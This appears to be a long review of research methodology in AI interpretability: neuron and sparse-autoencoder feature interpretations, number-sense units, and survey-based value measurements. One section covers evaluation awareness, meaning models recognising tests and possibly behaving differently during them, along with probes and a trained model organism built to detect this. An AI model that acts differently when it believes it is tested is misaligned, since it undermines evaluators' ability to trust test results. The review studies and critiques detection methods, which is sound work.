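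In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues argued that the comparison between neighborhoods and global geometry had mixed up two questions. The nearest-neighbor score depends only on which items are close, whereas CKA also depends on how similar they are numerically. They built a global measure that ignores the numerical values. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items, and then counted the links that two trees share. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models agreed significantly more than chance, and agreement generally increased with capability.

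You et al. take this as evidence that models share global relations as well as neighborhoods. However, the tree is partly a local measure, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. Two items share such a link if each is the other's nearest neighbor, so these links make up at least 512 of the tree's 1,023. This overlap helps explain why the tree measure and the nearest-neighbor score ranked the 204 pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97.

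The researchers then also required the lengths of the shared links to match. After rescaling the distances in each model, they gave every shared link the weight

w = exp(−|log(distance in model 1 / distance in model 2)| / τ)

where τ now sets the tolerance. A mismatch of 10 percent gives a weight of 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. The nearest-neighbor agreement fell to 86, 39 and 6 percent of its original strength at these settings, and the tree agreement fell to 83, 35 and 6 percent.

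A stricter rule inevitably causes some decline, as You and colleagues acknowledge. The figures for the two looser settings are about what a typical mismatch of 10 to 15 percent would produce. A mismatch of that size is weak evidence of similarity, because even unrelated items tend to be at similar distances in spaces with thousands of dimensions. More informatively, the improvement with capability also weakened as the rule became stricter. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), this distinction matters for the original theory because the idealized argument implies that distances match, while the nearest-neighbor score tests only which items are neighbors.

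You et al. found the same pattern in models of video and text, but their main experiments used the same 1,024 images and captions as the earlier studies. It is unknown whether the links of the tree would hold among millions of images.

The original authors have discussed the criticisms with both groups. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where she works, Maria Brbić recalls that her team contacted the original authors before publishing and that their response was "very constructive". The April critics thanked Phillip Isola, one of the four original authors, for engaging openly with their disagreements. It is not clear from either account which criticisms the original authors accept.

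## Neurons that seem to stand for a single concept

Each number in a network's activations is the output of one unit, or neuron. Researchers try to find out what a unit stands for by showing the network many inputs and noting which ones activate it most strongly. Studies of an image network and of a language model both found units with clear meanings, but those meanings depended on which images or sentences the researchers used. Both models are old and small by current standards. Researchers now use a different tool to look for concepts in larger models, and the choice of text affects those results too.

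### Units that respond to the number of dots

Newborns can roughly judge how many objects they see, and some neurons in monkeys' brains respond most strongly to a particular number. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) asked whether such neurons could arise from ordinary vision. They trained a network to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories, then showed it images of 1 to 30 dots.

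More dots usually cover more area, so a unit that seems to respond to number may really respond to area. The team therefore made three sets of images. In the first, all dots had about the same radius. In the second, the total area and average spacing of the dots were the same for every number. In the third, the dots had various shapes, and the outline around the whole group had the same length for all numbers above four. Each set had seven images for each of 16 numbers, making 336 images in total.

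The researchers recorded all 37,632 units in the network's last feature-detecting layer and ran an analysis of variance on each. This standard test divides the variation in a unit's responses into an effect of number, an effect of image set, an interaction (an effect of number that differs between sets) and noise. A unit counted as number-selective if it met three conditions:

1. The effect of number was significant (p < 0.01).
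2. The effect of image set was not significant.
3. The interaction was not significant.

The rule selected 3,601 units, or 9.6 percent. Each responded most strongly to one number and less to numbers farther from it, much like the neurons in monkeys. For more than half of the units, that number was 1 or 2. A small network given only these units' responses was 81 percent accurate at classifying whether two new images had the same number of dots, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a sense of number can emerge from the workings of the visual system alone.

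### Why more images remove the units

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with more images. The share of selective units fell to about 2 percent with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. In the same network with random weights, 12.8 percent of units passed with seven images per combination, and that share also shrank as they added images. They concluded that 336 images were far too few to test 37,632 units, and that the network had no number sense.

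The drop is important, but the large number of units tested doesn't explain it. A unit that responds only to noise meets the condition on number 1 percent of the time and each of the other two conditions 99 percent of the time. It therefore meets all three about 1 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99), which would produce some 370 false positives, only a tenth as many units as Nasr and colleagues found. This rate doesn't depend on the number of images, so adding images would not reduce the false positives to zero.

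The conditions on image set and interaction explain the drop better. A unit meets them when the test finds no effect, and with few images the test often misses real effects. Suppose a unit's average response differs between two of the image sets by a fifth of a standard deviation. With seven images per combination, each set contains 112 images, and a simple comparison of the two sets misses the difference 86 percent of the time. The miss rate falls to 52 percent with 20 images per combination and to less than 1 percent with 80. The same unit would therefore usually meet the image-set condition in the original study but almost never in the largest one.

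Most of the 3,601 units probably did respond to number, but also to the size, spacing or shape of the dots. The artifact was that they seemed to respond only to number. This is an inference, because Zhang and Wu do not report which condition removed the units. It rests on two facts: a real effect of number becomes easier to detect with more images, and chance alone would leave about 1 percent of units. The rule also becomes very strict in large samples, where a unit can fail because of a trivial dependence on dot size.

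Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to name the number of dots, using 9,600 images from the three sets, and about 60 percent of its units still passed the strict version with 100 images per combination. But that network had learned to give the same answer across exactly these three sets. When the dots varied 50 percent more in size than in training, its accuracy fell from 95.6 to 64.2 percent, though it remained accurate for 1, 2 and 4 dots. The share of selective units again dropped to zero.

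*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) seems to contradict the drop, because 10.5 percent of units passed with 40 images per combination. But the experiment tested only the numbers 0 to 4, so each image set contained 200 images, between the 112 that gave 9.6 percent and the 320 that gave about 2 percent. The design also made differences between the sets harder to detect. The images with no dots were identical in all three sets, and the researchers added random noise inside the network so that its responses to these images would vary.

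### What training adds

The untrained network had a higher percentage of selective units than the trained one in both follow-up studies (12.8 versus 9.6 percent in the first, 16.9 versus 10.5 percent in the second). These percentages are therefore no evidence that learning to recognize objects creates a sense of number. Nasr and Nieder argue that training still matters because the trained network's units responded much more consistently.

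In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (November 2026), Cho, Lee and colleagues looked for a task on which trained and untrained networks would perform differently. They applied the same selection rule to AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and found that 7.7 percent of units passed before training and 5.7 percent after. A simple classifier that read the selected units judged which of two images had more dots almost equally well before training (84.5 percent correct) and after (85.4 percent).

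The harder task used white and black dots and asked which image had the higher proportion of white ones. For example, one image might have 4 white dots out of 6 and the other 10 out of 20, so that the first has the higher proportion but the second has more white dots. On such conflicting pairs, classifiers using the untrained network were right 49.9 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while those using the trained network were right 60.6 percent of the time. On pairs where count and proportion agreed, the scores were 76.9 percent with the untrained network and 78.9 percent with the trained one. Cho and colleagues tested eleven other architectures, most with a single network each, and training improved the score on conflicting pairs in every one.

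The conflict score can mislead when reported alone. A version of AlexNet trained on images of random noise scored 72.5 percent on the conflicting pairs, well above the version trained on photographs. But it scored 52.3 percent when count and proportion agreed, and its overall accuracy was 56.4 percent, compared with 75.2 percent for the version trained on photographs. A classifier that tends to pick the image with fewer white dots would produce this pattern without distinguishing proportions well.

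### One neuron, several themes

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through it and recorded the 768 activations that summarize each sentence in the final layer. The sentences came from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For a given neuron, they ranked the sentences in each dataset by activation and read the top ten.

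On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had a clear interpretation of the neuron and been confident in it.

To find out how common this was, the team asked annotators whether sets of ten sentences had a theme. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, which is a weighted sum of all 768 activations with random weights. The rest contained sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

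| Sentences shown | Number annotated | Both found a theme | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The random sentences show that annotators weren't inventing most of the themes. But random directions had themes as often as neurons did, so finding a theme for a neuron is not evidence that BERT uses that neuron for a concept. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different themes across the four datasets, where one would mean the same theme in every dataset and four would mean a different theme in each.

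### Where the themes come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the narrowness of the datasets, the way BERT arranges sentences, and errors by annotators.

Each dataset covers a narrow part of the language, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its activations. The top sentences in two datasets therefore come from different regions of BERT's activation space, even when they strongly activate the same neuron. Similarly, a list of a country's northernmost towns can have a clear theme that isn't what "north" means. Italy's are mostly German-speaking and Alpine, while Chile's are in or near a desert.

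Lists of a neuron's top sentences have themes because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the few sentences farthest in some direction often belong to one cluster. The researchers measured how closely the distances among a neuron's top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a theme and 0.010 where they hadn't. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are so low that clustering may be only part of the explanation.

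Unusual sentences also appear on many lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 percent of Quora sentences filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. The illusion remained even when the researchers removed the most unusual 10 percent.

The annotators probably saw some themes that weren't there. One reported an average of 1.6 themes per set and another 0.56, although the annotators didn't all judge the same sets.

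The paper also distinguishes three ways BERT could represent a concept. A global concept becomes more common along some direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only among sentences like those in one dataset. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept becomes more common.

To look for directions, the team divided the sentences into five groups, from low to high activation of a neuron, and checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.9 percent did so in all four datasets. A word's frequencies in the five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, two of which are steady trends, so chance would produce a trend in 1.7 percent of pairs in one dataset and in almost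 none across all four. The 1.9 percent is therefore good evidence that BERT has some global directions. However, the words with the most consistent trends were mostly very common ones, such as "can", "is" and "are", which have little in common with the vivid themes in the top-ten lists.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers increasingly use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any one input, then reconstructs the activations from it. Each position in the list is a feature, which ideally stands for one concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, randomly chosen features were significantly easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons, and more specific.

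A sparse autoencoder learns its features from activations on some body of text, so the choice of text could determine which features it learns. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues. Using text formatted as chats, the researchers found a feature connected with refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

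But two autoencoders can differ even when they are trained on the same text. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and text and changed only the random seed. In one case, where the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared between seeds. A study that compares autoencoders trained on different texts therefore has to show that they differ more than two runs on the same text do.

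The amount of training text also affects which features an autoencoder learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Even the autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference. But for one type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even if most of its features would have been different with more training data.

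Ghosh and colleagues also varied which activations they used, but not how many. They chose activations either at random or by repeatedly picking the one farthest from those already chosen. Random selection gave better reconstructions, but the spread-out selection gave features with better labels in 79 percent of comparisons, as judged by whether a label predicted the feature's activity on new text. How interpretable a model's features seem therefore depends partly on how researchers sample its activations. All the training text came from a single collection of web pages, so the experiment does not show how much the features would change with a different kind of text.

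### Writing and testing the labels

Researchers usually label a feature by giving a language model the passages that most activate the feature and asking what those passages have in common. The source of the passages varies by method. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) lists one method that uses the Pile, a large general collection of text, and another that uses news headlines, Yelp reviews and material from Congress.

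Top passages can fit several labels equally well. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website, labeled as third-person singular verbs. New text written to fit this label did not activate the feature, which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the top passages fit the label, and only text with other verbs could show that it was too broad. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) avoids example passages by generating a label directly from the feature's direction in activation space. It labeled one feature "forever", which Neuronpedia had labeled more broadly as lasting and eternal states. Both papers chose their examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how common it is.

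Features also look more coherent than they are when judged by the passages that activate them most strongly. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people tried to spot the passage that did not belong among others that activated the same feature. They succeeded 65 percent of the time on average, but 78 percent when the passages came from the top tenth of activations. The top passages are not always misleading, though, because the most interpretable features were also easy to recognize at weak activations.

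A correct label can score lower than a worse one if the test sample is unrepresentative. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined features that respond to every token beginning with a certain letter and to some other tokens. On a sample with equal numbers of tokens from each group, the description "contains the letter" scored 0.78 and "starts with the letter" only 0.56, because descriptions that are too broad lose little of their score on such a sample.

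Suppose a feature responds to 1,000 of the 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary. A broad label covers 900 of them and 20 percent of the rest. A narrow label covers 500 of them and 0.5 percent of the rest. A common score for such labels is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

On a sample of the 1,000 tokens and 1,000 others, the broad label scores 0.86 and the narrow one 0.66. On the whole vocabulary, the broad label has 19,800 false alarms and scores 0.08, while the narrow one scores 0.50. The paper therefore recommends scoring labels on the whole vocabulary. This is practical for features that respond to single tokens, but not for features that depend on context, because there is no complete list of sentences to test them on.

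## Detecting whether a model knows it is being tested

Test results are a good guide to ordinary use only if a model behaves the same way in both. A model that recognizes tests might behave differently during them, so researchers want to measure this ability, which they call evaluation awareness. Several groups have built probes that separate test prompts from ordinary requests, and some have taken the high scores as evidence that models represent being tested. But a probe can also score well by detecting layout, because test questions are usually laid out differently from ordinary requests.

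### A probe for test prompts

Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested introduces the idea of testing. The answer also depends on how the question is phrased, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that phrasings that work for one model family do not work for others.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They wrote roughly 200 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" and recorded the activations once with "yes" filled in as the answer and once with "no". They used the average difference between the two sets of activations as a probe for evaluation awareness.

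Nguyen and colleagues tried the probe on 400 other prompts, some from tests and some from real users. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen user prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe reached 0.816 at its best layer, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. They concluded that the probe had learned something meaningful about evaluation.

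Length and special characters are only two of many surface cues. Noël later trained a classifier on the same 400 prompts using only word counts, and it scored 0.993. It associated words like "choices" with tests and words like "write" and "me" with users. This shows that wording alone is nearly enough to identify which of these prompts are tests, so any direction in the activations that tracks the wording will score well. It doesn't show that word counts are a better detector than the probe, because only the classifier learned from labeled prompts in this set.

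Nguyen and colleagues noticed some of this themselves. Their probe misclassified real users' questions as tests when the questions resembled benchmark problems, such as a request to find the two non-repeating elements in an array. It also flagged 94 percent of the prompts in a multiple-choice test of deception, but only 37 percent in a test made of short, realistic situations. The multiple-choice layout can't be the only cause, because the probe flagged 81 percent of a set of role-playing scenarios that had no answer options.

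### Crossing context with format

It is hard to detect whether a model knows it is being tested because a prompt's context (test or ordinary use) and its format vary together. Benchmark questions come with fixed headings and lettered options, while users write in any format they like. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the two by collecting prompts for all four combinations of context and format.

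| | Test context | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| **Free-form text** | Opening lines from MuTual | ShareGPT requests |

MMLU, ARC and GSM8K are standard tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic. ShareGPT is a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and MuTual is a test of reasoning about dialogues.

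The usual probe learns from only two of the four cells, benchmark questions and free-form user requests. To see why that isn't enough, let C be 1 for a test and 0 for ordinary use, and let F be 1 for benchmark format and 0 for free-form text. Suppose the probe's score is

score = aC + bF

In the two training cells, C and F are always equal. The score is a + b for every benchmark question and 0 for every user request, so the data determine only the sum of a and b. A probe that depends only on context (a = 1, b = 0) fits exactly as well as one that depends only on format (a = 0, b = 1). More prompts from the same two cells would not distinguish these two probes. Prompts from the other two cells would, because a free-form test prompt scores a and an ordinary request in benchmark format scores b.

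Devbunova used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to fill the cell for ordinary requests in benchmark format. The model sorted the ShareGPT requests by the kind of reasoning they needed and discarded those that suited none of the three benchmarks. It then rewrote the rest in benchmark style, keeping the content but leaving out the answer and any mention of a test.

Length was another possible cue, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT request had 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of ShareGPT requests from each band, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind with similar lengths. Only these two sets of prompts were matched. The MuTual lines are shorter and the rewritten requests slightly longer.

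### What the probes detected

Devbunova trained two versions of a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt, one using the usual two cells and the other using all four. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each version classified as tests at layer 24, alongside the percentages expected from a probe that classified prompts perfectly by context or by format.

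| Prompts | Context reader | Format reader | Probe trained on two cells | Probe trained on four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| MuTual opening lines | 100 | 0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| ShareGPT requests | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten ShareGPT requests | 0 | 100 | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The two-cell probe behaved almost exactly like a format detector. It was about 99 percent accurate on the kinds of prompts it was trained on, but its average accuracy over all four cells was 51 percent, about the same as guessing. Results at other layers were nearly identical.

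When DeepSeek made the user requests formal and impersonal without adding benchmark structure, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so formal language was not the cue. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the share classified as tests from between 55 and 70 percent to about 94 percent. The leaked answers had therefore made the effect of format look smaller than it was.

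Devbunova concludes that the usual method cannot isolate context, but does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness. The distinction matters because benchmark format is good evidence of a test. Even a model that is excellent at detecting tests would probably mistake a rewritten ShareGPT request labeled "ordinary use" for a test question, since it can't see the label and nothing in the prompt reveals where it came from.

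The same problem makes the four-cell probe's success less convincing. The opening lines of MuTual dialogues contain no question and no hint of a test, yet the probe classified all of them correctly. It may have learned to recognize MuTual's style, or its short lines, rather than anything about evaluation. Devbunova held back a fifth of the prompts for testing, but they came from the same sources as the training prompts. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from new sources as ordinary use, although these were harmful requests that researchers use to test safety.

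### Other models

Devbunova tested only linear probes on one model, and a nonlinear method or a larger model might give a different result. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked a range of open models directly whether prompts from the same four-way dataset were tests. The best AUROC across the 32 runs was 0.622. Devbunova's model scored 0.491, compared with 0.644 on ordinary transcripts, where format and context vary together.

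Probes did somewhat better than direct questions, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer of each of ten Google Gemma models. The averages over all layers were only 0.46 to 0.60.

Nayan and colleagues also argue that models represent testing in a way that does not depend on format. They trained a probe on the original versions of Nguyen's 400 prompts, and it kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on altered versions, even though the alterations made the model's own answers much worse. However, the alterations reported for this probe only added instructions before or after the prompt. They left the original wording intact, and Noël had already reached 0.993 on that wording using word counts.

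Larger models may rely less on format to recognize tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain why they thought a prompt was a test. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90 percent of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60 percent of those given by models with around 12 billion. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the trend is a reason not to assume that Devbunova's result holds for much larger models.

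### Sixteen matched pairs

Another way to keep a probe from picking up format is to build it from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) used 16 such pairs, matched in style, length and topic. For example, one prompt tells the model it is talking to "a real user" and the other says "an AI evaluator". The probe's direction is the average difference between the activations for the two prompts in each pair.

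Heidari and colleagues tested the probe on six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 real user requests. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. They acknowledge that the two sets of prompts differed in topic, style and length, but argue that the matched pairs make the probe unlikely to rely on such differences.

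The matching rules out the simplest version of Devbunova's objection, because lettered options and fixed headings cannot affect the direction if both prompts in a pair have the same layout. The direction could still reflect wording cues, because the two prompts must differ in some words. For example, "evaluator" suggests a professional role as well as a test, and many MASK prompts ask the model to play a spokesperson or a manager. A direction that responded to professional roles could separate MASK from user requests without representing tests.

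More pairs with the same wording would not solve this, just as more lists would not remove the difference between templates in the counting experiment.

Noël's measurements suggest that the effect of wording is large. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of announcing ordinary use and attached each combination to identical tasks. For a given combination, a single task already gave nearly the same direction as the full set, with a cosine of 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. Directions from different combinations had an average cosine of only 0.37. Sixteen pairs are therefore plenty to measure the effect of one wording, but not enough to exclude wording cues unless the wording itself varies widely among them. (In another published set, where the items also differed in surface form, one item gave a cosine of just 0.14, so the number of items mattered there.)

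The choice of wording can reverse the apparent relationship between a model's size and its probe score. Across four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations. Four models is a very small sample, but Noël also found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families.

### How good is an AUROC of 0.7?

Heidari and colleagues compared their probe with random directions, whose AUROC averaged about 0.5 at every layer. That average would be close to 0.5 on any set of prompts, because if one direction has an AUROC of 0.7, the opposite direction has 0.3, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either.

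Noël used a more demanding comparison on Nguyen's 400 prompts, keeping the pairs used to build a probe but randomly swapping which prompt in each pair was labeled as the test. Noël then took the layer whose AUROC was farthest above or below 0.5. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, probes built from these random labels averaged the equivalent of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the prompt layout. Heidari and colleagues used different prompts and models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a best-layer score just above 0.7 is weak evidence without a similar baseline.

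The result for Nemotron, one of the six models, is also hard to reconcile with a general signal for testing. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the probe's score over all the tokens in a prompt, the AUROC in the middle layers was about 0.3. The probe scored MASK prompts as less test-like than real user requests, although it scored prompts from two other benchmarks as more test-like.

### Checking probes prompt by prompt

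All these scores depend on labels for where each prompt came from. A better check would label whether the model recognized each prompt as a test. Heidari and colleagues looked for such recognition in what the models wrote and found that it barely correlated with the probe's score. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs showed no sign of recognition, so there was little for the probe to predict.

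In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026), Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, which gave them a label for each prompt. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations with ten probes, including one built from 16 pairs that came from the same source as those of Heidari and colleagues. None of the ten probes predicted the symbol reliably.

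The model mostly seemed to recognize tests by their question format. When the instructions gave no indication of whether it was being tested, it used the symbol in 99.7 percent of its answers to MMLU questions, 15 percent of its answers to real user requests, and only 5 percent of its answers to HarmBench, a safety test made of harmful requests. A good probe for this model should therefore respond partly to format, and a study that removed all format differences would also remove much of the recognition it was meant to measure.

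However, the symbol is an imperfect label. When the instructions stated that the model was being evaluated, it used the symbol in 94 percent of its HarmBench answers but in only 0.4 percent of its answers to a test of misbehavior by AI agents. Donnelly and colleagues built the probes on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, which may have made the symbol harder to predict.

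## Values and preferences read from forced choices

Researchers also ask language models questions that have no right answer, such as opinion surveys or choices between pairs of outcomes, and infer political views, cultural leanings or whole systems of values from the replies. In these studies, the permitted answers are part of the query set. Their order and labels can make a model appear to have an opinion, and leaving out "no preference" can make it appear to rank the outcomes.

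### Census questions and the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter, which was the usual way of comparing models with groups of people.

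People's answers divide evenly on some questions and lopsidedly on others. Americans split almost equally when asked their sex, for instance, but most answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. How evenly a model spread its answers, by contrast, depended mostly on its size and very little on the question.

The researchers then asked each question with its answers in every possible order, or in a sample of orders if there were too many, while keeping the letters in alphabetical sequence. A model that chooses an answer for its content should choose the same text whichever letter is beside it. But every model had a substantial bias toward the letter A. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 80 percent whatever text follows it. It seems to represent a population that is 80 percent male when "male" is listed first, and 80 percent female when "female" is listed first.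 Averaged over both orders, each answer gets 50 percent.

After this averaging, models that had not been trained to follow instructions gave nearly uniform answers, regardless of model size or question. The answers of models with this training varied more between questions but were still closer to uniform than to those of the US population. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but its answers were nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

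Near-uniform answers can also make a model seem to represent particular groups. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models without instruction training were most aligned with people who were moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in the same surveys, these groups' answers were the closest to uniform. By their measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a coin toss represents a group that splits 55 to 45 much better than one that splits 90 to 10, with distances of 0.005 and 0.51.

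### Fitting a utility function

Newer models answer multiple-choice questions much more consistently, and Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Utility Engineering* that these models have coherent values. The team wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

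Preferences are coherent in their sense if they cover every pair and contain no cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Coherent preferences can be summarized by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Since real choices are noisy, the team gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicted

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

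where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84 percent.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. The team fitted the 1,000 averages and variances to a model's choices on about 9,000 of these pairs, then predicted which option the model would favor in other, randomly chosen pairs. The predictions were right 92.0 percent of the time for GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with a model's MMLU score (correlation 0.76), and the share of sampled triples with cyclic preferences fell below 1 percent for the largest models.

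Mazeika and colleagues guarded against artifacts in several ways. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, so a constant preference for one letter would cancel out. They ran the same analysis on simulated random answers, which gave an accuracy of 50.3 percent. On GPT-4o and its smaller version, they also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced the letters with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and inserted the questions into long programming tasks. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these variations.

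These checks rule out random answers and many effects of wording, but they can't show that the consistent ordering reflects values. A program that always picks the longer text has no values, yet its choices contain no cycles and a utility function would predict them almost perfectly. Every reworded query also still forced a choice between two options.

The most widely discussed result came from outcomes that combined a number of lives with a country. For each country X, the team fitted the utility of saving N people as

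U(N) = a ln N + b

and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about 10 American lives were worth one Japanese life. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. A modest difference in utility can therefore become a large ratio. With a = 0.5, a difference of 0.35 gives a ratio of 2, and a difference of 1.15 gives a ratio of 10.

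### When a model always answers A

Newer models still show letter bias, but now mainly where their preferences are unclear. In such pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer A in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. For example, GPT-4o always answered A when the options were $3,000 and a car, but chose the same option in both orders when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Across many models, averaging over both orders made the utilities fit much better, as expected if always answering A means the model is indifferent.

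The same behavior could also come from a weak preference combined with a stronger bias toward the letter A. Suppose the log-odds of answering A are 2 + g when x is listed first and 2 − g when it is listed second, where g is the strength of the preference for x. If g = 0.5, the model answers A 92 percent of the time when x is first and 82 percent when x is second. It therefore chooses x 92 percent and 18 percent of the time, an average of 55 percent. Without the letter bias, it would choose x 62 percent of the time. Averaging over both orders keeps the bias from reversing the preference, but the result is so close to even that 20 answers would be too few to distinguish it from indifference.

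### Survey formats and a neutral option

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much a survey's format changes the answers of five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 opinion questions with data from 15 countries and converted the four-point answers to a scale from 0 to 1. They reversed the options, so that the list ran from "not at all important" to "very important". Separately, they varied whether the model replied with a number or with the full text of an option.

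Either change often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Neighboring answers on the scale are 0.33 apart, so a shift of 0.114 amounts to about one answer in three moving by one step. This is small for a single question but large enough to move a model from one country's typical opinions to another's.

The effects also appeared in decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated their preference between the two versions. On a scale from −1 to 1, asking for reasons before the rating moved the average preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77. Asking for reasons may change more than the format, though, since a model can reach a different judgment when it writes out its reasoning.

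Khan and colleagues then returned to the 11 countries in the exchange-rate study. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of countries, in both directions and three times each. With a four-point scale that had no middle option, the model favored some countries over others, as in the original study. With a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option every time, so all 11 countries received the same score.

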